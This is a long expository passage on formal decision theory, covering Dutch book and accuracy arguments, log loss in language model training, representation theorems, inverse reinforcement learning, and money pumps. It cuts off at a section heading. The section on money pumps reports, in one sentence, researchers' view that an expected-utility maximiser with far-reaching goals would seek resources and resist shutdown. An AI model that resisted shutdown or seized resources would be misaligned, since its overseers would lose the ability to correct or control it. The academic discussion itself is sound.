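The rules so far concern credences at a single time. Under conditionalisation, the standard rule for changing credences, an agent that learns E and nothing more should set its credence in A to its earlier credence in A given E. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* credits the philosopher Ian Hacking with pointing out in 1967 that the original theorem does not support this rule. An agent whose credences are coherent on Monday and again on Tuesday is safe from a Dutch book on each day, however its credences changed in between.

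The philosopher David Lewis found a way to exploit such an agent with bets on both days. He wrote the argument as a course handout in 1972, later printed as *Why conditionalize?*, and Paul Teller published it first, with his permission. Suppose the agent has repaired its credences to 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. It also gives a credence of 0.5 to the barometer's falling overnight, and 0.8 to rain given that it falls. Yet it plans to raise its credence in rain only to 0.6 if the barometer does fall. A bookmaker who knows the plan can offer two bets in the evening:

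- For $0.80, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, with a refund if the barometer doesn't fall.
- For $0.10, a ticket that pays $0.20 if the barometer falls.

Both tickets are fair by the agent's evening credences. If the barometer doesn't fall, the agent gets its $0.80 back on the first ticket and loses $0.10 on the second. If it falls, the agent gains $0.10 on the second ticket, but the bookmaker buys back the first for $0.60, which is all the agent now thinks it is worth. The agent loses $0.20 on that ticket and $0.10 overall. It therefore loses $0.10 in either case, although its credences were coherent on both occasions. If it planned to move above 0.8, the bookmaker would reverse the bets. Brian Skyrms later proved the converse, that an agent who plans to conditionalise is safe from such schemes.

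The standard versions of these theorems assume that the agent will learn exactly one proposition from a list of mutually exclusive ones and become certain of it. J. Dmitri Gallow calls the assumptions about possible evidence non-trivial in the PhilArchive abstract of *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import* (2019). After glimpsing the barometer in poor light, for example, the agent might have a credence of only 0.7 that it has fallen, up from 0.5. Richard Jeffrey proposed taking a weighted average in such cases. If the credence in rain is 0.8 given a fall and 0.2 otherwise, the new credence in rain is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. This rule has its own pair of Dutch book theorems, under further assumptions. Rescorla's *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* covers evidence that had a credence of zero beforehand, such as an exact reading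 on a continuous scale. He proves that only one generalised rule avoids a sure loss in the cases he considers.

The philosopher David Christensen objects that beliefs held at different times need not agree. A bookmaker can exploit a husband and wife jointly if their credences differ, yet nobody concludes that either is irrational. The analogy works well for someone who unexpectedly changes their mind, but less well for the agent with the barometer, which already knows on Monday what it will do on Tuesday and can work out the loss in advance.

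Certainty about evidence also conflicts with a slightly stricter betting test. An agent with a credence of 1 in a proposition that could be false will pay $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise, so it might lose money and cannot gain any. Abner Shimony argued in 1955 that rational agents should avoid such bets. But conditionalisation makes the agent certain of its evidence, and most evidence could be false. Hájek answers that the agent can consistently accept the bet, since it is sure it won't lose.

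### The inaccuracy of incoherent credences

Hájek reports another of Christensen's objections, which imagines a Bayesian Thought Police that tortures anyone who breaks the rules of probability. Everyone would then have a practical reason to obey the rules, but the torture would not show that incoherent beliefs are defective as beliefs. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce argued for the rules by assuming only that credences are better the closer they are to the truth, so his argument involves no money or threats.

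The Brier score measures how far credences are from the truth. It assigns 1 to each true proposition and 0 to each false one, then adds up the squared differences between these values and the credences. If it rains, an agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain scores (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it stays dry, the two terms swap and the total is the same. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in both cases. Lower scores are better, so these credences dominate the incoherent ones.

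A diagram with credence in rain on one axis and credence in no rain on the other shows why. Rain corresponds to the point (1, 0) and dry weather to (0, 1), and the coherent pairs lie on the line between them. The Brier score is the squared distance from the agent's point to the end that matches the actual weather. The nearest point on the line to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), and the shortest path meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either end is 0.02 + 0.50, so moving to (0.5, 0.5) lowers the score by 0.02 whether or not it rains. An agent already on the line can't move closer to one end without moving further from the other.

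De Finetti had proved the general result for the Brier score. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) extends it to a broad class of error measures called proper scoring rules. For any incoherent set of credences in finitely many events, some coherent set has a lower total penalty whatever happens, and no other set is sure to have a lower penalty than a coherent one. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) describes the coherent set that improves on an incoherent one as the closest to it, by a measure of distance that depends on the scoring rule.

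A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster minimises its expected penalty only by reporting its actual credence. For example, a forecaster with a credence of 0.7 in rain expects a Brier penalty of 0.21 for that proposition if it reports 0.7, but 0.25 if it reports 0.5 or 0.9. Strict propriety is enough to prove dominance in the rain example, where the agent has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. Exactly one of these propositions is true, so the agent's total penalty is twice what a forecaster with a credence of 0.5 would expect for reporting 0.6. Under any strictly proper rule, that forecaster expects a lower penalty for reporting 0.5, so credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have a lower total penalty whatever the weather.

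Strict propriety also ensures that no rival set of credences has a lower penalty than a coherent agent's in every case. If one did, the agent would expect it to have a lower penalty, which strict propriety rules out. The betting and accuracy criteria therefore exclude the same credences, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014) prove for a large class of strictly proper rules in *Dominating countably many forecasts*. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) reports a similar equivalence for conditional credences.

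### The choice of score

The argument fails if we add up the absolute differences between credences and truth values without squaring them. The agent has a total error of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 whether or not it rains. A rival with credences x in rain and y in no rain has an error of 1 − x + y if it rains and 1 + x − y if it doesn't. These add up to 2 for every x and y, so they can't both be below 1, and no rival dominates the incoherent agent.

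With three possibilities, absolute error can penalise coherent credences more than incoherent ones. Suppose tomorrow will bring rain, snow or dry weather. Credences of 1/3 in each have a total error of 4/3 whatever happens, while credences of 0 in each have a total error of 1. If the errors are cubed, the equal credences with the lowest total are about 0.41 in each, which are also incoherent. The table compares these measures with the logarithmic score, which is log₂(1/x) for a credence of x in a truth and log₂(1/(1 − x)) for a credence of x in a falsehood.

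| Measure of error | Total for 0.6 and 0.6 | Total for 0.5 and 0.5 | Best equal credence in three exclusive possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared (Brier) | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1/3 |
| Logarithmic | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1/3 |
| Absolute | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Cubed | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

Defenders therefore need a reason to prefer strictly proper rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* surveys several attempts to derive the acceptable measures from simpler principles. One of Joyce's conditions in 1998 was that if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is more accurate than either. Absolute error violates this condition. If it rains, credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain have a total error of 1. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same error, and so does the halfway set, 0.55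 and 0.55. But someone who thinks absolute error is the right measure will see no reason to accept the condition.

Joyce gave a better reason in 2009. Someone who knows that rain, snow and dry weather each have an objective chance of 1/3 should surely have a credence of 1/3 in each, so no acceptable measure of inaccuracy can make those credences dominated. The same reasoning applies to every coherent set of credences, since any of them could match the known chances. It does not apply to credences of 0.6 and 0.6, because chances obey the rules of probability and so could never match them. The argument assumes that chances obey those rules and that credences should match known chances. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) describes a separate Dutch book argument for the second assumption, but relying on it would make Joyce's argument depend on betting.

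Richard Pettigrew has defended the choice in several ways. With Hannes Leitgeb, he derived the Brier score from geometrical principles. His later work with Robert Williams uses calibration, the match between credences and the proportion of propositions that are true. They argue that if one must give several propositions the same credence, the most accurate credence is the proportion of them that are true. If exactly one of three propositions is true, that credence is 1/3, but the absolute and cubed measures favour other values. Any continuous rule that passes this test and adds up the penalties for separate propositions is strictly proper.

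A critic can still call the argument circular. The definition of strict propriety weights the penalty for a truth by the credence p and the penalty for a falsehood by 1 − p, which assumes that every forecaster's credence in the negation is 1 − p. The agent in the example would weight both penalties by 0.6, which gives a lower Brier penalty for reporting 0.5 in rain (0.300) than for reporting its actual credence of 0.6 (0.312). A strictly proper rule therefore encourages honesty only in forecasters who are already coherent. The arguments from chance and calibration partly answer this criticism because they don't start from the forecaster's expectations, but they add assumptions that a critic can reject.

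Dominance is also a poor guide to repairing the agent's credences. Suppose the agent has heard a reliable forecast of a 60% chance of rain. The obvious repair is to keep its credence in rain at 0.6 and lower its credence in no rain to 0.4. That pair scores 0.32 if it rains and 0.72 if it doesn't, so it doesn't dominate the original pair. The only coherent pairs that do have a credence in rain between about 0.49 and 0.51, and the agent's evidence counts against all of them. The theorem shows that the agent's credences are defective, but the agent needs its evidence to decide which to change.

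### Logarithmic loss in language models

Developers pretrain large language models with a strictly proper rule. The model reads a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Its loss is log₂(1/p), the rain forecasters' penalty from the first section, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Training adjusts the model to reduce its average loss. If a phrase continues with "rain" 70% of the time and "sun" 30%, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 give the lowest average loss, about 0.88 bits per token, while 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.10. Training therefore tends to move the model's probabilities toward the frequencies in its training text.

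Developers use a final calculation, the softmax, to turn the model's raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, so its next-token probabilities are coherent even before training. The loss alone would not make them coherent, because it depends only on the probability given to the token that occurred. A model free to give every token a probability of 1 would have no loss. The accuracy theorem, by contrast, requires penalties for confidence in falsehoods as well as for doubt about truths.

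A language model can have coherent probabilities for the next token and still give incoherent answers about the weather. Suppose someone asks a model "Will it rain tomorrow?" and, in a separate conversation, "Will it stay dry tomorrow?" The model might give "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4 both times. Each pair adds up to 1, but if we read the two "yes" probabilities as credences, they are the incoherent credences of the example. If the training data contained both questions with true answers, changing 0.6 to 0.5 each time would lower the combined loss from 2.06 to 2.00 bits. Training therefore pushes the model towards consistency, but the push may be weak, because few texts contain such pairs and the model has limited capacity to fit them all.

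A model also achieves low loss by predicting what people write, which may be false. A model that accurately predicts text repeating a popular misconception has to give the misconception a high probability, even if the model's internal states also contain signs of the truth. After pretraining, developers usually train models further, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards particular answers or actions and need not use a proper scoring rule. Experiments are needed to determine how coherent the resulting models are.

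### Coherent but unreasonable credences

Every coherent set of credences passes both tests, including absurd ones. Suppose an agent in a desert has a credence of 0.99 in rain and 0.01 in no rain every day, however long the drought lasts. On a dry day its Brier score is 1.96, much worse than the incoherent agent's 0.52. It still isn't dominated, because it would score 0.0002 if it rained. A bookmaker who knows the climate will take its money almost every day, but can't arrange bets at its prices that guarantee a profit whatever the weather. The agent could even be obeying conditionalisation, if it began with a strong enough conviction that droughts are about to end. Criticising that conviction requires a standard for choosing a prior (the credences an agent has before the evidence arrives), and neither argument provides one.

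## Do an agent's preferences fix its beliefs and values?

The betting and accuracy arguments take an agent's credences as given and test whether they are coherent. Another family of theorems starts from the agent's preferences among options and derives its beliefs and values from them. A woman who carries an umbrella may think rain unlikely but hate getting wet, or she may think rain nearly certain and mind getting wet only a little. That one choice doesn't show which is true, and the theorems concern whether a complete set of her choices would.

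### Utility when the probabilities are known

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern simplified the problem in the 1940s by supplying the beliefs. Their agent chooses among lotteries with stated probabilities, so only its utilities are unknown. They used four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
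- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in its ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% leads to the same result in both cases, and likewise for every other percentage above zero.

Suppose an agent likes a beach holiday best, a city holiday next and staying at home least. We can give the beach a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. By continuity, some gamble between the beach and home is exactly as good as the city. If that gamble has a 70% chance of the beach, the city's utility is 0.7. In a coin toss between the city and home, independence lets us replace the city with its equivalent gamble, which gives a 35% chance of the beach and otherwise home. Every lottery over these three options reduces to some chance of the beach in this way, and that chance is the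 lottery's expected utility.

The numbers 1 and 0 were arbitrary, so the utilities are unique only up to a choice of unit and zero, like temperature. The theorem gives no way to compare two agents' utilities, because each agent has its own scale. It is also debatable whether the 0.7 measures how much the agent wants the city, since an agent that dislikes risk might demand a high chance of the beach before giving up a guaranteed city holiday.

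People often violate independence. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979 that most of their subjects preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice is the first with both chances of winning divided by four, so independence requires the same preference in each. No utility function fits both preferences.

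### Probabilities from preferences

Outside casinos, choices with uncertain outcomes rarely come with stated probabilities. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived the probabilities from preferences as well. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, describe his framework as a set of possible states of the world and a set of acts, which are functions that assign a consequence to each state. Carrying an umbrella, for example, keeps you dry if it rains and is a useless burden if it doesn't.

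Savage assumed that preferences among acts are complete and transitive. His version of independence, the sure-thing principle, requires an agent comparing two acts to ignore any states in which they have the same consequence. He also assumed that the ranking of consequences is the same whichever event occurs, and that an agent's choice of which event to bet on does not depend on the prize. The agent must prefer at least one consequence to another. Finally, for any strict preference between two acts, the agent must be able to divide the world into events so improbable that changing either act's consequence in any one of them would not change the preference.

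An agent that would rather win a prize if it rains than if it stays dry must consider rain more probable. We can measure its credence in rain by comparing rain with ten coin tosses, where the agent is equally happy to bet on any of the 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails. If it would rather bet on rain than on 614 of the sequences, but would rather bet on 615 of them than on rain, its credence is between 0.5996 and 0.6006. More tosses narrow the range, and the axiom about dividing the world ensures that fine enough comparisons always exist. By Savage's theorem, exactly one probability function fits the preferences, with a utility function that is unique except for the choice of unit and zero point.

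Richard Jeffrey, who proposed the rule for uncertain evidence, wanted a theory without separate acts, states and consequences. In his theory, an agent has preferences among propositions, including propositions about its own actions. It prefers A to B if it would rather A were true. If A and B cannot both be true, the utility of "A or B" is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory in the 1960s.

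Its uniqueness clause is weaker than Savage's. Set the utility of a proposition that is certain to be true at 0, and let P and u be a probability and a utility function that fit the preferences. For a suitable number c, another pair fits them equally well:

P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + c·u(A)) and u′(A) = u(A) / (1 + c·u(A))

Suppose rain and dry weather each have a probability of 1/2, with utilities of 1 and −1. If c is 1/2, rain gets a probability of 3/4 and a utility of 2/3, while dry weather gets a probability of 1/4 and a utility of −2. Every proposition keeps the same product of probability and utility, and the agent's preference ranking doesn't change. The agent's preferences are therefore consistent both with thinking rain and dry weather equally likely and with thinking rain three times as likely as dry weather.

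The only limit on c is that 1 + c·u(A) must be positive for every proposition A to which P gives a positive probability. The preferences therefore fix a single probability function only if utilities have neither an upper nor a lower bound. James Joyce later removed the freedom to choose c by adding the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely, but those judgements are beliefs that the preferences do not determine.

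### Utilities that depend on the state

Savage's stronger uniqueness clause assumes that a prize is worth the same to the agent in every state of the world. Suppose a farmer is indifferent between winning a prize if it rains and winning the same prize if it stays dry. He may give each a credence of 1/2, or he may be fairly sure of rain but value money four times as much in a drought, when his crop fails. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane analysed the general problem, known as state-dependent utility, in 1990. In the table, u is the ordinary utility of a prize to the farmer.

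| Description of the farmer | Credence × utility if it rains | Credence × utility if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Money is worth the same in both states | 1/2 × u | 1/2 × u |
| Money is worth more in a drought | 4/5 × 0.625u | 1/5 × 2.5u |

All four products equal 0.5u, so the two descriptions predict the same choice for every set of prizes. The farmer's preferences fix only the product of credence and utility in each state. Savage's axiom that consequences are ranked the same way in every state does not help, because multiplying all the utilities in one state by a positive number does not change their ranking.

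*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that infinitely many probability functions are consistent with the same preferences. It explains that Savage's probability is unique only if we assume that a consequence has the same utility in every state, which his axioms do not imply. Even if a person had probabilistic beliefs and obeyed every axiom, no choice could test whether Savage's numbers were that person's beliefs. In *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, Wakker and Zank (1999) also drop the axiom that the prize does not affect which event an agent bets on, and they obtain a theory of state-dependent utility that does not need a probability function. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler accept that preferences do not determine a unique probability function and give an economic reason for selecting one.

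A defender of Savage can reply that the table should list "money in a drought" and "money after rain" as separate consequences, so that each can have a fixed utility. But Savage's theorem also needs constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. One such act would give the farmer money in a drought even if it rained all summer. Gaifman and Liu call this the problem of constant acts, and propose to solve it by letting utilities depend on context.

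### Axioms about the available options

Theorists call the assumption that constant acts exist, and assumptions like it, structural because they concern how many options there are, not whether the agent ranks them sensibly. Transitivity, by contrast, is an axiom of rationality, and an agent that violates it seems to have made a mistake. Savage's proof also requires the agent to have preferences about ten coin tosses and about ever finer divisions of the world, but it isn't a mistake never to have considered ten coin tosses. Completeness is hard to classify. Theorists often list it among the axioms of rationality, but a person who can't rank two careers may just lack a preference.

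The precise numbers come from the structural axioms. A few bets leave a range of credences open, just as the hospital administrator's decisions left a range of prices per life. With few options, there may not even be a probability function that fits the agent's ranking of events. De Finetti proposed plausible rules for ranking events by likelihood, such as that adding to two events a possibility that neither includes does not change their order. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg described a ranking of the events formed from five states that obeys all of his rules but matches no probability function. The ranking doesn't look irrational, and the structural axioms exclude it only by requiring more events to compare.

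Savage's proof requires an unlimited set of comparisons, which matters more to someone observing a real agent than to a theorist describing an ideal one. A person makes a limited number of choices in a lifetime, and most of the comparisons in the theorem are hypothetical. Researchers who fit utilities to language models can ask thousands of questions, but not an unlimited number.

### From a representation to a state of mind

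The philosopher Lyle Zynda argued in 2000 that Savage's theorem does not show that an agent's degrees of belief are probabilities, even if the agent has preferences over a rich enough set of options and we treat utilities as independent of the state. He described an alternative scale, b = 9p + 1, where p is Savage's probability, so beliefs run from 1 to 10. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain become 6.4 and 4.6. These break the addition rule because they add up to 11, while certainty is 10. An agent could still use them by subtracting 1 from each before multiplying by utilities. Its totals would be nine times the expected utilities, so it would make all the same choices.

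Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, give a more extreme example of a belief function, 1/(1 − p) − 2, which equals the odds minus 1. It assigns −1 to an impossible proposition and infinity to a certain one. Savage proved that only one probability function fits the agent's preferences under the rule of expected utility, but other belief functions fit the same preferences under other rules.

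Zynda concluded that only the features common to all these scales are real, which leaves only how an agent's beliefs rank in confidence. Meacham and Weisberg object that it would then be meaningless to say that someone thinks A much more likely than B, or is more confident of A than someone else is. But these differences help to explain how long people deliberate. Almost nobody needs to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but choosing between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one takes longer.

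Measurement theory offers a defence of the standard reading. With enough propositions, the order itself contains the missing information. An agent thinks rain is three times as likely as snow if it can divide rain into three cases, each exactly as likely as snow. We can also compare two people's confidence in rain by how many coin sequences each would exchange for a bet on rain. On this view, Zynda's scale, odds and probability are different ways of writing down the same facts, and probability is the most convenient.

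Meacham and Weisberg raise another objection, which choosing a scale does not answer. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes suffers a blow to the head and acquires the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences stay the same. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger but still acts to keep her safe. The theorem assigns him credences and utilities he no longer has. It shows only that his preferences match those of some possible agent that maximises expected utility. To conclude that Holmes is that agent, one needs an extra premise, which Meacham and Weisberg call Representation Accuracy: if a probability function and a utility function represent someone's preferences, they describe that person's actual credences and utilities.

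They argue that the premise fails whether it is read as a claim about psychology or as a definition. The psychological claim has no evidence behind it, because real people don't satisfy the axioms. For example, many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer. As a definition, the premise makes the theory trivial. Anyone who has credences and utilities in the defined sense already maximises expected utility, so advising them to do so is pointless, and people who violate the axioms have no credences at all.

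Some defenders reply that the Holmes example is impossible, because a man whose every choice protects Irene Adler does not want to harm her. This is convincing if choices are the only evidence of belief and desire. But David Christensen points out that beliefs are also connected to emotions such as fear. Someone who knows that cockroaches are harmless may still leave the room to avoid one, and it would be odd to infer from that choice alone that this person thinks cockroaches are dangerous.

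Christensen treats the link between belief and preference as a requirement of rationality. If you are more confident of B than of A, you ought to prefer a prize that depends on B to the same prize depending on A. He argues that a rational agent's credences must therefore be the probabilities given by the theorem. Meacham and Weisberg answer that credences of 1/(1 − p) − 2, where p is the theorem's probability, also meet the requirement, because they put propositions in the same order. Their answer is weaker if the two scales differ only in notation.

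Economists can avoid the dispute by claiming only that people behave as if they maximised expected utility. Dekel and Lipman say the goals of economic theory are prediction and understanding, and they judge representation theorems by whether they serve those goals. Meacham and Weisberg object that the "as if" claim merely restates the axioms. Logically it does, but a compact restatement can still help predict new choices, as long as those choices are of the kind the preferences already cover.

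Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, accepts that the constructed probabilities need not be anyone's credences. He wants to start with credences that Joyce's accuracy argument has already shown to be coherent and derive rules for preference from them, rather than infer credences from preferences. This approach does not need Representation Accuracy, but an observer must then learn the agent's credences in some other way.

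### Inferring goals from behaviour

The same ambiguity arises in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and researchers assume that the agent tries to make the total large. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) connects this method to the theorems of Savage and of von Neumann and Morgenstern. It adds that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers, also relies on the assumption that a reward or utility function describes what people prefer.

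Since people make mistakes, most of these methods assume noisy rationality, under which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × utility). A larger β means fewer mistakes. If two options differ in utility by 1 and β is 1, a person chooses the better one about 73% of the time. The same is true if they differ by 2 and β is 1/2, so choices alone can't distinguish a careful person with weak preferences from a careless person with strong ones. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, adds that a learned reward can reflect beliefs and constraints the model leaves out. For example, a driver who avoids a bridge may dislike it or think it is closed.

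Different ways of distributing rewards along the route to a goal can also produce the same behaviour. Suppose a robot is three steps from a charger and can press "forward" or "wait". One reward function gives it 3 points on arrival, and another gives it 1 point for each press of "forward". Both favour pressing "forward" until the robot arrives. In general, one can assign every state a number called a potential and add each step's change in potential to the reward. Over a whole journey, these changes add up to the difference between the final and initial potentials, so the best behaviour stays the same. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), expert behaviour in a known environment identifies the reward only up to such a potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rewards may also differ freely in situations that the agent's behaviour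 never leads to.

The reward can even just describe what the agent does. If a driver turns left 80% of the time and right 20%, rewards of log 0.8 and log 0.2 reproduce these frequencies exactly, without attributing any goal or foresight to the driver. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that this method always works unless one restricts the rewards in advance.

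Changing the environment can remove part of the ambiguity. If an engineer swaps what the robot's buttons do, an agent that wants to arrive will press "wait", which now moves it, while an agent rewarded for pressing "forward" will keep pressing it and never move. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that behaviour in several environments can guarantee that the inferred reward transfers to new ones, even if the behaviour does not fully identify the reward. The environments must differ enough in how actions change the state.

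Other researchers add assumptions. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for rewards that are sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere, or that have a simple mathematical structure. Sparsity would favour a reward of 3 points on arrival. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a normalisation, a convention that selects one reward from each set of equivalent ones. Like the convention that utilities do not depend on the state, this convention makes the answer unique without any evidence that the agent has that particular reward.

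### Unknown biases

These results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is the procedure, biases included, that turns rewards into behaviour. Suppose a man on a diet eats cake every evening. He may plan well and want cake, or he may want to lose weight and give in to temptation. He may even want never to eat cake, but have a planner that always picks the worst action by his own standards. They point out that for any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour. This is true even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation doesn't help.

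A preference for simple explanations does not exclude the strange ones, because they are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that outputs both. Adding one short instruction to apply the planner to the reward makes that program output the behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a program that outputs the behaviour needs only a few more lines to output a pair in which the man wants nothing and his planner is a list of what he does. Another short addition gives a reward of 1 for whatever he does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.

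The reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only adds a minus sign to the reward and another to the planner. A machine that adopted it would predict the man's behaviour perfectly but would do the opposite of what he wanted if it tried to help him.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the empty ones. They argue that a sensible planner has to include a lot of detail about human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the planner would have to specify why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Complexity also depends on the programming language, and one could contrive a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. But in any reasonable language, simplicity can't distinguish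 the sensible explanation from its reverse, whether or not the conjecture is true.

People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these do not come from observation alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour models in which people make good use of limited time and computing power, which would narrow the range of possible planners. An observer of an AI system also has evidence that the theorem does not cover, such as the system's training and internal workings. Using that evidence still requires a view about which internal states count as goals.

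In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) try to avoid choosing one true reward by asking whether a system behaves as if it were trained to pursue some sparse reward. In artificial environments with ten states and four actions, they trained classifiers to distinguish policies computed to maximise a reward from random ones. The most useful feature was how often a policy stayed in the same state, which random policies did more. They then fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model from Meta, on mathematics problems, scoring either every token of the answer or only one random token. A classifier given the model's internal activations could tell which scoring method had been used, including on a second set of problems. This shows that the density of the training signal affects the model's activations, but a model trained on one token per answer need not be more goal-directed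 than one trained on every token.

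## Must an agent that cannot be exploited maximise expected utility?

Representation theorems describe agents that satisfy certain axioms, but they give no reason to expect that any particular agent will. Some AI researchers think competence supplies the reason, because an agent that breaks the axioms will sometimes throw away things it wants. Their argument has two premises:

- An agent that does not maximise expected utility will follow a dominated strategy in some situations.
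- Sufficiently capable agents do not follow dominated strategies.

If both are true, sufficiently capable agents maximise expected utility, or at least behave as if they did. *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* (2022) describes a similar philosophical argument about how people ought to choose. Steve Omohundro used the argument in the late 2000s to predict how machines will choose, and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it in several essays, including *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Yudkowsky thinks an advanced AI will by default look to us like an expected utility maximiser, at least approximately, if we can't see it acting against its own interests. It might still waste effort in ways too subtle for people to notice. Researchers worried about AI often add that a maximiser with far-reaching goals would seek resources and resist being shut down.

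### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent given its preferences, that leaves the agent worse off by those same preferences. Yudkowsky's first example is someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose this agent will pay $1 for each improvement and starts with a mushroom pizza and $10. It pays $1 for pineapple, $1 for onion and $1 to get mushroom back. It now has its original pizza and $7, and after two more rounds it has $1.

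An agent that knows the offers in advance can avoid being exploited by this series if refusing an offer ends the trading. It foresees that accepting onion would lead it to buy back the mushroom pizza, so it stops at pineapple. It has spent $1 on a pizza it likes better than its first one.

Even this agent loses money in a different series of offers. It starts with an onion pizza, and a trader offers to end the trading at once for $1. If it refuses, it can swap the onion pizza for pineapple, which also ends the trading. If it refuses that too, it chooses between onion and mushroom. At the last step it would choose mushroom, so at the middle step it would take pineapple to avoid mushroom. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave it with pineapple, so it pays the $1 to keep the onion pizza. It could have kept that pizza for nothing by refusing both offers and choosing onion at the end.

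Yudkowsky also describes a pump for agents that violate independence. It works on the people in the previous section who preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. A draw gives them a 75% chance of getting nothing. Otherwise they get the prize selected by a switch, which is initially set to the sure 3,000. Before the draw, they pay 1 to move the switch to the 80% chance of 4,000, because this gives them a 20% chance of 4,000 overall. If the draw doesn't leave them with nothing, they pay another 1 to move the switch back, because they now prefer the sure 3,000. They lose 1 or 2 compared with never touching the switch. The pump works only if the agent decides afresh at each step. An agent could instead move the switch once and stick to its plan, even though it would prefer to move the switch back after a favourable draw.

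### Wald's complete class theorem

Yudkowsky describes these demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and names the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument. The theorem compares policies, which specify what an agent will do after each possible observation. A policy is dominated in Wald's sense if another policy does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one.

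Suppose a farmer's utility from planting rice is 10 in a wet year and 0 in a dry one, while millet gives 0 and 10. Barley gives 4 in both. Tossing a coin between rice and millet gives an average of 5 whether the year is wet or dry, so barley is dominated. Barley also never maximises expected utility, because if the farmer's credence in a wet year is p, rice has an expected utility of 10p and millet 10(1 − p), and the larger of these is at least 5. If barley gave 6 in both years, no mixture of the other crops would dominate it, and it would be the best choice for a farmer with a credence of 0.5.

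Wald's theorem generalises the example. If there are finitely many states and actions and the agent may randomise, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some credences that give every state a probability above zero. If the farmer can consult a forecast first, the undominated policies are those she could follow by updating such credences by conditionalisation and then choosing the crop with the highest expected utility.

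The theorem derives credences from utilities, and it needs a utility for every result. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, which gives its own argument for expected utility, objects that this requirement assumes much of what the theorem is meant to prove. For example, a farmer who can't rank a large harvest against a free summer can't supply the utilities the theorem needs.

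### Thornley's objection

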